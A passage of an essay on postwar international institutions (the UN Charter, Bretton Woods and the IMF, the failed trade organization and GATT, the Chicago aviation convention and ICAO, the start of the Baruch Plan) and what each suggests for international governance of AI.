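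The Charter was also easier for senators to accept than the Covenant had been. The veto met Lodge's objection to Article 10, because the Council could not order American troops into action against the American government's wishes. Under Article 43, each country would also settle what forces to provide in a separate agreement, which it would have to ratify. Harry Truman, who became president when Roosevelt died in April 1945, later wrote that without the veto "no arrangement would have passed the Senate". The Senate approved the Charter on 28 July by 89 votes to 2.

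The Charter entered into force on 24 October 1945, when all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. Two and a half years had passed between the first meeting of Welles's committee and Dumbarton Oaks, and the great powers needed almost six more months to agree on the voting rule. The San Francisco conference was the shortest stage, at two months, and the Charter entered into force four months later.

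These dates also rule out the atomic bomb as a cause. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, six weeks after the delegates had signed the Charter and nine days after the Senate vote. Truman had received a proper briefing on the bomb only in late April, around the time the conference opened, and hardly any delegates knew it existed. The bomb may have hurried some later ratifications, but the text was already final. States did respond to the bomb in 1946, when they created the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The UN is therefore poor evidence that fear of a new technology can drive states to build institutions.

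### Whose order was it?

The historian Mark Mazower argues in *No Enchanted Palace* (2009), which Taha summarizes in *The Mystic Wand of Participation*, that the founders wanted to preserve empires at least as much as to secure peace. Mazower calls the UN "a warmed-up League", new mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to it. Its ideas came from British imperial thinkers, above all Jan Smuts, whose plan had also helped to shape the League. Columbia Magazine's *Book Review* describes Smuts as a white supremacist who wrote the preamble to the Charter, although James credits its opening, about saving later generations from war, to the American delegate Virginia Gildersleeve. Taha objects that Mazower plays down the American contribution, and the minutes that Wertheim quotes strongly support this objection.

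The provisions on colonies still support Mazower. The Charter set up a trusteeship system to supervise territories on their way to self-government or independence. It covered the League's old mandates, territories taken from the defeated powers, and any colonies that rulers such as Britain and France chose to place under it. Under Article 73, the rulers of all other colonies accepted a "sacred trust" to develop self-government, but the article did not mention independence. Their main verifiable duty was to send statistics to the UN.

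The Charter signed at San Francisco proclaims the "sovereign equality" of all members, but most colonized peoples had no delegation there. India and the Philippines had delegations while still under British and American rule, respectively. Forde and Evatt's second cable shows India's representatives sitting in a meeting of the British Commonwealth. Only four African countries took part, and Smuts, the prime minister of South Africa, was the most prominent delegate from south of the Sahara.

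Wertheim disputes Ikenberry's account of how the United States restrained its own power. Wertheim argues that the planners wanted military supremacy first and took up a universal organization to make it acceptable, after removing the obligations that might have bound them. Wertheim seems to have the stronger argument about the Council, because a state that can block any enforcement action has accepted little restraint. But the United States gave the same protection to the Soviet Union, its most likely rival, so it was at least willing to give something up for Soviet membership.

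The great powers defended the veto in their joint statement, arguing that they could not be expected to accept a duty to act on a decision they had opposed. A Council vote to use force against the United States or the Soviet Union would in effect have been a vote for a third world war. The League had promised more on paper but could not keep the great powers as members, whereas no permanent member has ever left the UN.

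This is a good defence of the veto over sanctions and force, but a much weaker one of the veto over investigations. Stalin dropped his demand for a veto over discussion, which suggests that the great powers could have given up more than they said. The colonial provisions had little to do with preventing a world war, although Britain might well have refused to sign a Charter that opened its empire to outside control. The exclusion of colonized peoples did not last. The UN grew from 51 original members to 193, according to UN Chronicle's *The Story of the Charter* (2025), and former colonies became a majority in the Assembly during the 1960s. The Council, however, still has the five permanent seats created in 1945.

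### The Cold War reaches the Council

On 16 February 1946, less than four months after the Charter entered into force, the Soviet Union cast the first veto, on a resolution about foreign troops in Syria and Lebanon. By 1947, in Wertheim's account, the Council was deadlocked. In May 1948 the Soviet Union used the double veto to stop an inquiry into the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The permanent members never agreed on the armed forces that Article 43 was meant to provide. In 1949 the Assembly asked them to limit their use of the veto, but in October the American president of the Council reported that Soviet opposition had made agreement impossible.

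The Council could still act where the interests of the United States and the Soviet Union did not conflict. By August 1954 it had decided 727 questions by vote. Permanent members often abstained, and because an abstention by then did not count as a veto, this allowed resolutions on the fighting in Indonesia, Kashmir and Palestine to pass.

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Council could support military action only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings to protest that the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. The Soviet Union returned in August and resumed its vetoes. In November the United States persuaded the General Assembly to claim a power to recommend the use of force, though not to order it, whenever a veto had stopped the Council.

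## Bretton Woods and the trade organization that failed

While some American officials planned the United Nations, others planned institutions for money and trade. The United States led the efforts to create both the International Monetary Fund and the International Trade Organization, and spent years preparing for each. The Fund came into being in December 1945, but the trade organization never did. American power and careful preparation cannot explain why only one succeeded, so comparing the two helps to show what made the difference.

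### Money between the wars

When a government devalues its currency, its exports become cheaper abroad. This can help its factories, but only until other governments do the same, as many did in the early 1930s. Governments also imposed exchange controls, which required importers to get official permission to buy foreign currency, and they favoured trade within blocs such as the British Empire. The value of world trade fell by about two-thirds between 1929 and 1933.

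According to a history published by the IMF (1998), John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White, the Fund's two main designers, thought these policies had begun in the 1920s as a result of the Versailles peace settlement. American officials went further, believing that trade barriers and unpaid war debts had helped cause German and Japanese aggression. Mikesell (1994), an economist who worked under White, calls the causality "ambiguous" in his memoir, *The Bretton Woods Debates*. But the belief was politically useful because it let the US Treasury present a technical monetary scheme as a way to prevent another war.

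### Keynes's bank and White's fund

Keynes, the most famous economist of the time, developed his plan after the British government asked him in November 1940 to answer German propaganda about a "New Order" for Europe. White, the US Treasury's chief international economist, wrote an outline in December 1941, just after the United States entered the war. Neither had seen the other's proposal when he wrote his own.

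Both plans were meant to help countries that were spending more abroad than they earned there. Such a country eventually runs out of foreign money, and if nobody will lend to it, it has to cut its imports or devalue. The plans differed mainly in where the loans would come from.

Keynes proposed an International Clearing Union, which The Spectator (1944) compared to an ordinary bank that lets its customers overdraw. Suppose Britain bought $100 million more from the United States than it sold there. The union would debit Britain's account and credit the American account by that amount in bancor, a new international currency. The United States could then spend its bancor in any member country. Each member's quota would limit its overdraft, but nothing would limit the credit a member might have to accept. Members would pay charges on large surpluses as well as large deficits, which would put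 some pressure on creditors to buy more from abroad.

Under White's plan, members would pay gold and their own currencies into a fund, and a country in difficulty would draw the currency it needed from the fund. A creditor could therefore lose no more than it had paid in.

The US Treasury objected that, in the worst case, Keynes's plan would have the United States supply $30 billion of goods on credit. Keynes had suggested quotas worth 75 per cent of prewar trade, or about $38 billion in total. If the American quota was $8 billion, the other members could overdraw by $30 billion between them and spend all of it on American goods. The British side replied that other countries would have surpluses too, and that the union's board could restrain heavy borrowers. These were reasonable points, but the Americans thought Congress would never accept a commitment without a fixed limit. The American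 subscription to the Fund was eventually $2.75 billion.

The IMF's history attributes the victory of White's plan to American economic and political power, not to better arguments. Boughton (2002), in *Why White, Not Keynes?*, adds that White was more multilateral than Keynes and cared more about monetary discipline. Both explanations seem right, because American power meant that an American plan would win but did not determine its contents. The British had at first preferred direct deals with Washington that left their own currency bloc in place, and a different American official might have accepted that.

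### Thirty-one months of drafting

White's first full draft, dated April 1942, was very ambitious. It would have let the Fund object to a member's banking and price policies and required members to start lowering trade barriers within a year of joining. A companion bank, which became the World Bank, would have financed a corporation to increase supplies of raw materials, and the bank's members would have had to endorse a charter of human rights. White readily dropped the parts that intruded on other departments, and by the time negotiations with foreign governments began, those departments were defending the rest of the plan.

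The British and American governments published their plans in April 1943, and experts from nineteen countries discussed them in Washington that June. Officials from the two governments then met nine times in September and October and continued negotiating by cable until they published a Joint Statement of principles in April 1944. Keynes gave up the clearing union but won easier access to loans and a transition period in which members could keep their exchange controls. In June, seventeen countries sent experts to Atlantic City, where they proposed about seventy amendments.

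The 44 delegations that met at Bretton Woods on 1 July 1944 therefore had a text to work from, and they finished in three weeks. Mikesell calls the conference "a drafting meeting" with "a facade of democratic procedure". American technicians worked for the conference secretariat and the US delegation at the same time, and were well placed to keep out proposals that conflicted with the Joint Statement.

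The delegates still had to agree on quotas, which determined what each country paid in, how much it could borrow and how many votes it had. In April 1943 White had asked Mikesell for a formula that would rank the United States first, followed by Britain, the Soviet Union and China, because President Roosevelt wanted the four main allies at the top. Mikesell spent four days trying different weights and adjusting his estimates of national income. His formula added 2 per cent of national income, 5 per cent of gold and dollar reserves, 10 per cent of average imports and 10 per cent of the largest variation in exports, then increased the sum by the ratio of exports to national income.

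A country might have a national income of $10 billion, reserves of $1 billion, imports of $1 billion, and exports of $1 billion that had varied by $500 million. The four parts of the formula would be $200 million for income, $50 million for reserves, $100 million for imports and $50 million for the variation in exports, a total of $400 million. Because exports are a tenth of income, the quota would be 10 per cent higher than that total, or $440 million.

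No honest version of the formula put China above France, so the Treasury changed the figures. At the conference, Mikesell gave the quota committee a twenty-minute talk on the scientific basis of the numbers without revealing the formula. Pierre Mendès-France, the head of the French delegation, became furious when he learned that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place. India had built up large sterling balances by supplying Britain during the war and asked for the right to convert them into other currencies, but Britain refused.

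### The rules and the votes

The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945) required each member to set a par value for its currency in gold or US dollars and keep the market rate within 1 per cent of it. A member could propose a new par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term the Articles did not define. The Fund could not object to changes totalling up to 10 per cent of the original value. It could refuse changes beyond that total, but not because of the member's social or political policies.

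Members normally paid a quarter of their quota in gold, or less if their reserves were small, and the rest in their own currency. A member could then buy foreign currency worth up to a quarter of its quota each year, until the Fund held twice the quota in the member's own currency. Britain, with a quota of $1.3 billion, could buy up to $325 million a year and about $1.6 billion in all.

Each member had 250 basic votes plus one vote for every $100,000 of its quota. The United States had a quota of $2,750 million and therefore 27,750 votes. The 44 quotas agreed at the conference came to $8,800 million, which made 99,000 votes in total with the basic votes included. The American share was 28.0 per cent.

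| Country | Quota ($ million) | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,750 | 27,750 | 28.0% |
| United Kingdom | 1,300 | 13,250 | 13.4% |
| Soviet Union | 1,200 | 12,250 | 12.4% |
| China | 550 | 5,750 | 5.8% |
| France | 450 | 4,750 | 4.8% |
| Panama | 0.5 | 255 | 0.3% |

The Fund took most decisions by a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States needed allies to get its way. Changes to quotas and amendments to the Articles needed four-fifths of all votes, so members with more than 20 per cent could block them. The United States could do this alone, as The Spectator (1943) had noticed when White's plan came out, and Britain and the Soviet Union could have done it together.

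This veto depended on a country's share of the votes, unlike the one in the Security Council, so a country could lose it as its economy shrank relative to others. But members raised the threshold for major decisions to 85 per cent before the American share fell below 20 per cent, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent today, can still block them.

The Fund had no inspectors and relied on members to report their reserves and exchange restrictions. It could stop lending to a member that broke the rules or, eventually, require it to leave. Because exchange rates are public, the Fund could easily spot a forbidden devaluation, but punishing one was harder. In January 1948, France introduced multiple exchange rates over the Fund's objections. It lost access to the Fund's money for more than six years, but it was already getting dollars directly from the United States.

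### A treaty in force, and a system that was not working

American bankers opposed the Fund, and Senator Robert Taft said that lending to poor and unstable countries would be "pouring money down a rat hole". The Treasury sent its economists across the country to give speeches arguing that stable currencies would help prevent a third world war. Mikesell, who gave many of these speeches, describes them as "litanies of unrealistic promises". Congress approved membership in July 1945 through ordinary legislation rather than as a treaty, with a Senate vote of 61 to 16.

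Britain's acceptance depended on American money. Keynes asked for $6 billion and got a loan of $3.75 billion, on the condition that Britain make sterling convertible within a year of the loan taking effect. People who earned pounds through trade could then exchange them for dollars.

The Articles could take effect only after governments holding 65 per cent of the quotas accepted them. The Articles took effect on 27 December 1945, seventeen months after the conference and four days before the deadline for original members to sign.

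The Soviet Union was not among the signatories. White had argued since 1942 that leaving it out would be an "egregious error". The conference raised the Soviet quota from $900 million to $1.2 billion and let members change their par values freely if this did not affect other countries' transactions, as the Soviet delegates had asked. The delegates signed the conference's final act, but Stalin decided against joining. Mikesell knew of no official reason but suspected a general retreat from the capitalist countries. Membership would also have required the Soviet Union to disclose the size of its gold reserves, which its delegates had treated as a military secret.

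Sterling became convertible on 15 July 1947. Holders of pounds rushed to change them into dollars, and Britain suspended convertibility on 20 August, having used up most of its American loan. The Fund was far too small to help. It had begun lending only that March, and the most Britain could borrow from it in a year was less than a tenth of the American loan. Marshall aid, the American programme of grants and loans to Western Europe, then supplied most of the dollars the region needed.

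European governments also set up a payments union in 1950. It offset members' debts against one another and gave credit for the remainder, much as Keynes had proposed. Mikesell argues that the payments union was necessary because White's plan lacked such a mechanism. The main West European currencies became convertible for foreign holders only at the end of 1958, more than fourteen years after Bretton Woods. In August 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and by 1973 the major currencies were floating. The delegates' system thus worked roughly as intended for less than thirteen years. The Fund survived by turning to other work, mainly lending to countries in financial crisis.

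Bretton Woods therefore shows only that governments signed an agreement quickly. The agreement still mattered because it gave them terms to work toward during the years when they could not meet them, and an organization that was already running when they could. Mikesell doubts that the Fund and the World Bank would have been created if their planning had not been well advanced before the war ended, because governments then had more urgent problems that neither institution could solve.

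### The Havana Charter

The trade organization's history went back nearly as far. In 1942, in return for wartime aid, Britain had promised to work with the United States towards ending discrimination in trade, and the State Department published detailed proposals in December 1945. Preparatory meetings followed in London and Geneva. Delegates from 56 countries met in Havana in November 1947, and 53 of the countries signed the final act in March 1948.

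White had cut his plan back until other departments would accept it, but the Havana delegates kept adding to theirs. By then the charter covered tariffs, employment, foreign investment, cartels, commodity agreements and economic development. It gave each member one vote, so the United States would have had the same formal power as Panama. Many governments had also obtained exceptions to the trade rules because they were worried about their reserves or their young industries.

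President Truman sent the charter to Congress in April 1949. Like the Bretton Woods agreements, it needed only a simple majority in each house, but it never came to a vote. William Diebold's *The End of the I.T.O.* (1952) describes an alliance between protectionists, who thought the charter opened American markets too far, and "perfectionists" in business, who thought its exceptions left foreign markets too closed. Few people outside the government cared enough to defend it. A House committee held hearings in the spring of 1950, the Korean War began in June, and in December the administration announced that it would not ask Congress again to approve the charter. Other governments had been waiting for the United States, and the organization was never established.

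Timing and subject matter may both explain why Congress approved the Fund but not the trade charter. Congress voted on the Fund in wartime and considered the charter four years after the war ended, which fits the view that a critical juncture had closed. Tariff cuts also have identifiable losers in particular industries and congressional districts, while few voters could have said how a currency's par value affected them. The charter might have struggled even in 1945, though it would have been shorter then, with fewer exceptions for its opponents to attack.

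Trade rules survived because the negotiators had a fallback. At the preparatory talks in Geneva in 1947, 23 governments bargained over tariffs product by product and agreed on some 45,000 reductions. They put these into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), together with enough of the draft charter's rules to stop governments from undoing the cuts by other means. Truman could accept the agreement under powers Congress had already given him to reduce tariffs. Eight governments, including the United States and Britain, began applying it provisionally on 1 January 1948, and the others soon followed.

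The GATT was meant to last only until the trade organization took over, but governments applied it provisionally for 47 years before the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Legally it had no organization of its own, and its staff formally belonged to an interim commission for the trade organization that never opened. Governments could keep older laws that conflicted with many of its rules, and a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Even so, successive rounds of talks cut rich countries' average tariffs on industrial goods from over 20 per cent to under 5.

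This is one of the more useful postwar results for the method claim. The governments that wanted lower tariffs used powers they already had instead of waiting for a universal charter. This worked because each tariff cut immediately benefited the country receiving it, so the agreement did not need a strong organization to sustain it.

### A Bretton Woods for AI

Bretton Woods has been proposed as a model for AI for several years. In *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, Greenspon (2020) included the International Monetary Fund among eleven precedents and concluded that a successful system would need both real benefits and enforcement. Recent comparisons are often looser. In *The 2026 Impact Summit could become the Bretton Woods of AI*, Bindra (2025) hoped that the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi would be a historic moment in which India set out how AI should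 serve people.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (2025) calls for a "Bretton Woods for algorithms" with compatible national standards, transparency and trusted exchange of data. It is partly a response to *An Era of Possibility* (Shanmugaratnam, 2025), a lecture at the IMF in which Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, described belief in multilateralism as "at its weakest in 80 years" and proposed a scientific body for AI safety like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Compatible standards and shared evidence could be valuable, but neither was distinctive of Bretton Woods. The IMF was unusual because its members pooled money, borrowed on conditions and voted according to what they had paid in.

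In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named international financial standards, aviation rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models for governing AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Financial standards are a different precedent from the International Monetary Fund, because committees of national regulators write most of them, including the bank rules tightened after the 2008 financial crisis.

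Some proposals that don't use the Bretton Woods name are closer to how the Fund worked. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 suggested shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Like the Fund, these would let members draw on a common stock. But a government can print its own currency to pay its subscription to the Fund, while somebody has to buy the chips, which lose value quickly. Borrowers also had to repay the Fund, whereas a country that uses a chip for a month has nothing to return. A pool of chips would therefore need continuing donations, which the participants expected governments, businesses and philanthropies to provide.

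In AI, the closest counterpart to the dollar is access to the best models. In 1944 every government expected to need dollars, and the United States could attach conditions to supplying them. PYMNTS reports that technology executives have proposed a US-led coalition to supervise access to the most powerful models. A member that broke the rules could presumably lose access, much as France lost the use of the Fund. The threat would be weaker if the member could get a similar model elsewhere, as France could with dollars. Private companies own the leading American models, whereas the American government controlled its own subscription to the Fund.

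Weighted voting would be easy to copy, but governments would struggle to agree on the weights. White's first table of quotas gave the United States 61 per cent of the total, far more than he wanted, so he had the formula rewritten. A formula based on compute might well produce a similarly embarrassing result. Mikesell's experience suggests that governments would first settle the ranking and then look for numbers to justify it. Par values have no good counterpart, because no single public figure shows whether a country is handling AI safely the way an exchange rate shows whether it has devalued.

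AI companies have also revived White's argument about the Soviet Union. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The coalition that PYMNTS describes would exclude China. The Fund managed without the Soviet Union because that country traded little with the members and its exchange rate hardly affected them. A body that shared out access to American models could probably manage without China for similar reasons, but a body meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model would need China.

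## Civil aviation: the Chicago Convention of 1944

For about twenty years before governments agreed on the rules that still govern international flights, campaigners argued for the far more radical idea of an international body that would own the world's large aircraft. Their proposals, which the historian Waqar Zaidi traces in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), began in Britain in the 1920s and peaked around the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932. Under some plans, Zaidi writes, states would hand their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations and keep only light aircraft. The League would run an airline and use its own air force to enforce international law.

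The plans covered airliners because a government could convert them into bombers. In *World police for world peace*, Holman (2009) attributes the idea's popularity in Britain to an old liberal belief that international law could prevent war, combined with a new theory that nothing could stop a bomber. Most of the campaigners thought bombers could keep the peace in the right hands, so they did not want to abolish them.

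Governments never agreed on who should control a global air force. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that many of the proposed forces amounted to particular countries' air forces, often the planner's own, under an international flag. Britain also wanted to keep bombers to police its empire, and Germany walked out of the disarmament conference in October 1933.

The idea of an international air force returned during the Second World War. According to Zaidi, its American supporters included a lobby that wanted peacetime work for the enlarged aviation industry. The idea led to Article 45 of the UN Charter, under which members are to keep air force units ready for joint action. But these were to be national units, not an international force, and like the other forces meant for the Security Council, they were never created.

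### Americanization or internationalization

International ownership of airlines failed for more commercial reasons. During the war Britain concentrated on building fighters and bombers, while the United States built transport aircraft that could carry passengers as soon as peace came. Jeffrey Shane, in The Air & Space Lawyer (2019), quotes a 1941 British government report that described a choice "between Americanization and internationalization" and favoured internationalization as better for Britain. Zaidi likewise finds that British plans for a powerful international authority were partly a defence against American airlines. Most internationalists in the United States, like officials and the industry, wanted little regulation. The United States had the most airliners, so it would have had to give up the most under international ownership, and it had little to gain.

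Americans still disagreed about how to use their lead. Juan Trippe, the head of Pan American, which had a near-monopoly on the country's international routes, wanted the government to "seek landing rights without offering them". Vice President Henry Wallace wanted publicly owned international bodies to run the routes, an idea that the congresswoman Clare Boothe Luce called "globaloney". President Roosevelt wanted airlines of all nations to compete freely. Like the planners of the International Monetary Fund, many officials in Washington believed that economic friction had helped to cause the war. Free competition would also have favored American airlines, which would have won most of the business.

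### Five weeks in Chicago

Planning began in 1943, and Canada produced a draft treaty in March 1944. The planners could also build on the 1919 Paris Convention, which recognized each state's control of the airspace above it and set out technical rules in annexes. In September 1944 Roosevelt invited 54 governments to Chicago, where the conference opened on 1 November. Only the Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia stayed away. The Soviet government objected to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, though it may simply not have wanted foreign airlines flying over its territory.

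Adolf Berle, who in 1940 had doubted that the United States would ever join another League, chaired the conference and led the American delegation. He was willing to give a world body authority over technical standards, so that pilots would meet the same signals everywhere, but not over the airline business. Britain's Lord Swinton wanted to limit the number of flights on each route, share them among countries in proportion to traffic, and set minimum fares. Canada wanted an international regulator that could decide which airlines flew where and what they charged.

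Australia and New Zealand revived the most radical idea, a single company owned by all nations that would fly the main international routes. According to the American Historical Association, they wanted this partly for security, because ordinary commercial planes had carried paratroopers behind enemy lines during the war. The conference rejected the proposal.

The commercial argument was about what delegates called the freedoms of the air.

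| Freedom | Example for an American airline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fly over Ireland without landing | Separate agreement, which most states later joined |
| Second | Land in Ireland to refuel | The same agreement |
| Third | Carry passengers from New York to London | Left mainly to deals between pairs of states |
| Fourth | Carry passengers from London to New York | Left mainly to deals between pairs of states |
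| Fifth | Pick up passengers in London and take them to Paris, on a flight from New York | Left mainly to deals between pairs of states |

The fifth freedom caused the most trouble. When passengers on a New York to Paris flight got off in London, American airlines wanted to sell the empty seats to people travelling on to Paris. Britain feared that this would let them take over traffic within Europe. Roosevelt warned Winston Churchill that Congress might be less generous with wartime aid if Britain blocked an agreement, but Churchill would not give in.

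The delegates left the disputed matters out of the main treaty and finished on 7 December. The Chicago Convention recognizes each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, and an airline needs a state's permission to run scheduled flights there. A side agreement offered all five freedoms to any state willing to grant them in return. Few states joined it, and the United States itself gave notice of withdrawal in 1946.

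By then the United States and Britain had made their own agreement, in Bermuda in February 1946, while Britain was waiting for Congress to approve its postwar loan. Britain gave up fixed limits on the number of flights, and the United States let the airlines' trade association set fares, subject to both governments' approval. Many other pairs of countries copied these terms, and governments still negotiate most commercial rights bilaterally. Welch Pogue, chairman of the American aviation regulator, had argued all along that access to the American market was too valuable a bargaining chip to give up in a multilateral agreement. The Bermuda agreement suggests that he was right for the United States.

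An interim organization started work in June 1945, six months after the conference, and the convention entered into force in April 1947. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970. Its absence did little harm, because few foreign airlines could fly there anyway and other countries did not need its consent to fly among themselves.

The convention does little about the danger that had inspired the earlier schemes. It applies only to civil aircraft, not to those that armed forces, customs and police use. Under Article 4, states promise not to misuse civil aviation, but nobody checks whether they keep that promise. Governments agreed on aviation partly because they stopped trying to solve its military problem.

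### How a safety standard takes effect

The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal that now has 193 member states. Its standards are in annexes to the convention and cover matters such as pilots' licences, air traffic control and the transport of lithium batteries. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which includes a chapter on ICAO by David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, describes how the agency adopts them. A panel of experts drafts a standard, and a technical commission of nineteen members reviews it. The Council can then adopt it if two-thirds of its 36 members vote in favour.

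A standard takes effect unless at least 97 states, currently a majority of the members, register disapproval within about three months. No legislature has to ratify it, so ICAO can update its rules without renegotiating a treaty. A state can opt out, but it must tell ICAO how its own rules will differ, and ICAO informs the other members.

In February 2013, for example, the Council adopted an annex on safety management. Among other things, it requires each state to have enough qualified staff to oversee its aviation industry. Fewer members objected than were needed to block it, and it applied from that November.

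ICAO audits each state's aviation laws and regulator and publishes the results. It does not inspect airlines itself and cannot ground an aircraft. Regular audits of all members began only in 1999, more than fifty years after the Chicago conference. When a 2016 audit led to a serious safety concern about Kyrgyzstan, experts from four countries went there to train officials, and three others donated courses.

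States with large markets impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards. It puts a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets them and in Category 2 if it does not, for instance because the regulator lacks trained staff or adequate inspection procedures. In May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2. It announced that it had found several failings but did not list the standards Mexico had missed. Mexican airlines could continue their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes. The FAA gave Mexico technical help and restored its rating in September 2023.

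The European Union bans airlines it considers unsafe, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. A small country therefore has a strong reason to comply even though ICAO itself can't punish it.

### A plan to certify countries' oversight of AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted and could enforce them. It would certify countries, and each country would supervise its own companies. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

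The paper suggests that certified countries might require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues later proposed banning training. Large AI developers would need licences too, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre would have to account for its chips and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. Countries that could not afford a regulator could ask the international organization to monitor companies for them.

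If a country failed certification, other countries would refuse to import products that relied on its AI, and could also stop selling it chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would not have to find the political will to punish each violation. But they acknowledge that if one important market left, it could start a wider collapse.

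Leaving inspection to national regulators also makes inspections less likely to expose a company's secrets to foreign rivals. The international body would still need some technical knowledge to write good standards, so some risk would remain.

The paper recommended that states agree on the structure of the system within six months of a global summit. Governments held a summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023, but three years later they have not created the organization. The proposal is now cited mainly in the literature, in reviews such as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Company leaders such as Sam Altman still point to aviation rules as a model.

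The plan also assumed that the leading AI countries would soon license developers at home or do something similar. Chesterman observes that outside the European Union, governments have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage. Until countries set up their own regulators, an international organization that certifies those regulators can't do much.

### Testing the comparison

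To support the plan, Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. ICAO probably deserves some of the credit, but aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting also improved greatly. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that national regulators, airlines and others working within ICAO's framework are responsible for much of the direct effect on safety.

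The framework works as well as it does partly because air accidents are hard to hide. A crash leaves wreckage and usually a flight recorder, for which ICAO sets the standards. The convention requires a country to hold an inquiry into any fatal crash of a foreign aircraft on its territory, and to let the aircraft's home country send observers. Regulators can then find the fault and correct it in every similar aircraft.

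Some AI failures are just as obvious, but many are not. If a cyberattack takes down a hospital's network, the hospital may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one, and the only useful records may belong to the developer. Some laws require companies to report serious incidents, but no treaty gives foreign investigators a comparable right to take part in the investigation. An agreement on reporting and investigation could copy this part of the aviation system without waiting for a new organization to certify anyone. It would not help if the first accident were so severe that learning from it came too late.

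Aviation also had the advantage that every country wanted its aircraft to be able to land abroad. An airline gains nothing by inventing its own radio signals, so most states would follow many of the standards even if nobody enforced them. AI companies that sell in many countries want compatible rules because these would save them money, but weak rules would serve this purpose as well as strict ones. A model can also work well for users abroad without meeting any safety standard. Competition gives governments a reason to tolerate developers that skip slow safety tests. Trager and colleagues accept that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation.

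Losing market access is also a weaker threat for AI than for aviation. Officials can see where an aircraft is registered and refuse it permission to land, but they would struggle to tell whether a foreign manufacturer had used an uncertified model to design a car or write its software. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods and few companies can make the best ones. Cutting off chips would put real pressure on a country that has to import them, but much less on one that can make its own.

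The largest difference may be where the danger comes from. The FAA could pressure Mexico because Mexican airlines needed the American market more than American airlines needed Mexico's. The companies building the most capable AI models are mainly in the United States and China, the countries best placed to punish others. It is hard to see who would downgrade either of them, or what would happen if they downgraded each other.

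Countries generally rely on the regulator in a manufacturer's home country to certify a new aircraft, and the FAA had left much of the work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. ICAO had no power to ground the remaining aircraft, but China and many other countries did so before the FAA acted. They could protect themselves by closing their airspace to the aircraft, but countries have no comparable way to keep out a stolen AI model or a pathogen designed with one.

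Finally, Trager and colleagues leave out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, much as the Chicago Convention leaves out military aircraft. They expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector, and think agreement there will be easier. National rules often make the same exception. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds such exceptions across its sample and notes that governments often do not publish the rules that apply instead. In aviation the exception does little harm to passenger safety, because a bomber does not make an airliner less safe. But a government could adapt an AI model licensed for civilian use to military use, or move a risky project into a military programme to avoid the licence.

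## The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1945 to 1949

The delegates at Chicago agreed on rules for civil aircraft by leaving military aircraft out. Negotiators could not divide atomic energy this way, because the same uranium and many of the same plants could serve power stations or bombs. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the dangerous parts of the field under an international authority and eventually to give up its weapons. The Soviet Union did not accept, and in August 1949 it tested a bomb of its own. Of the postwar cases, atomic energy most closely resembles AI, because the technology was new and dangerous and the leading country expected to lose its lead within years.

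### From Bohr's appeals to a UN commission

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the problem to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to President Roosevelt that August, about a year before the first bomb test. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, summarized in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr predicted a postwar arms race that he thought only international control could prevent. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks, but did not explain how control would work. Churchill disliked the idea, and in September he and Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret.

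That same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, warned the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union did so in five.

After the bombing of Hiroshima, governments adopted much of Bohr's argument. On 15 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that the bomb had brought destruction on a new scale, that no adequate military defence against it existed, and that no country could keep a monopoly of it. They called for a UN commission, and Stalin agreed to one in Moscow in December. On 24 January 1946, ten weeks after the declaration, the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's members and Canada. But the governments had agreed only to study the problem.

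### Why the consultants rejected inspection

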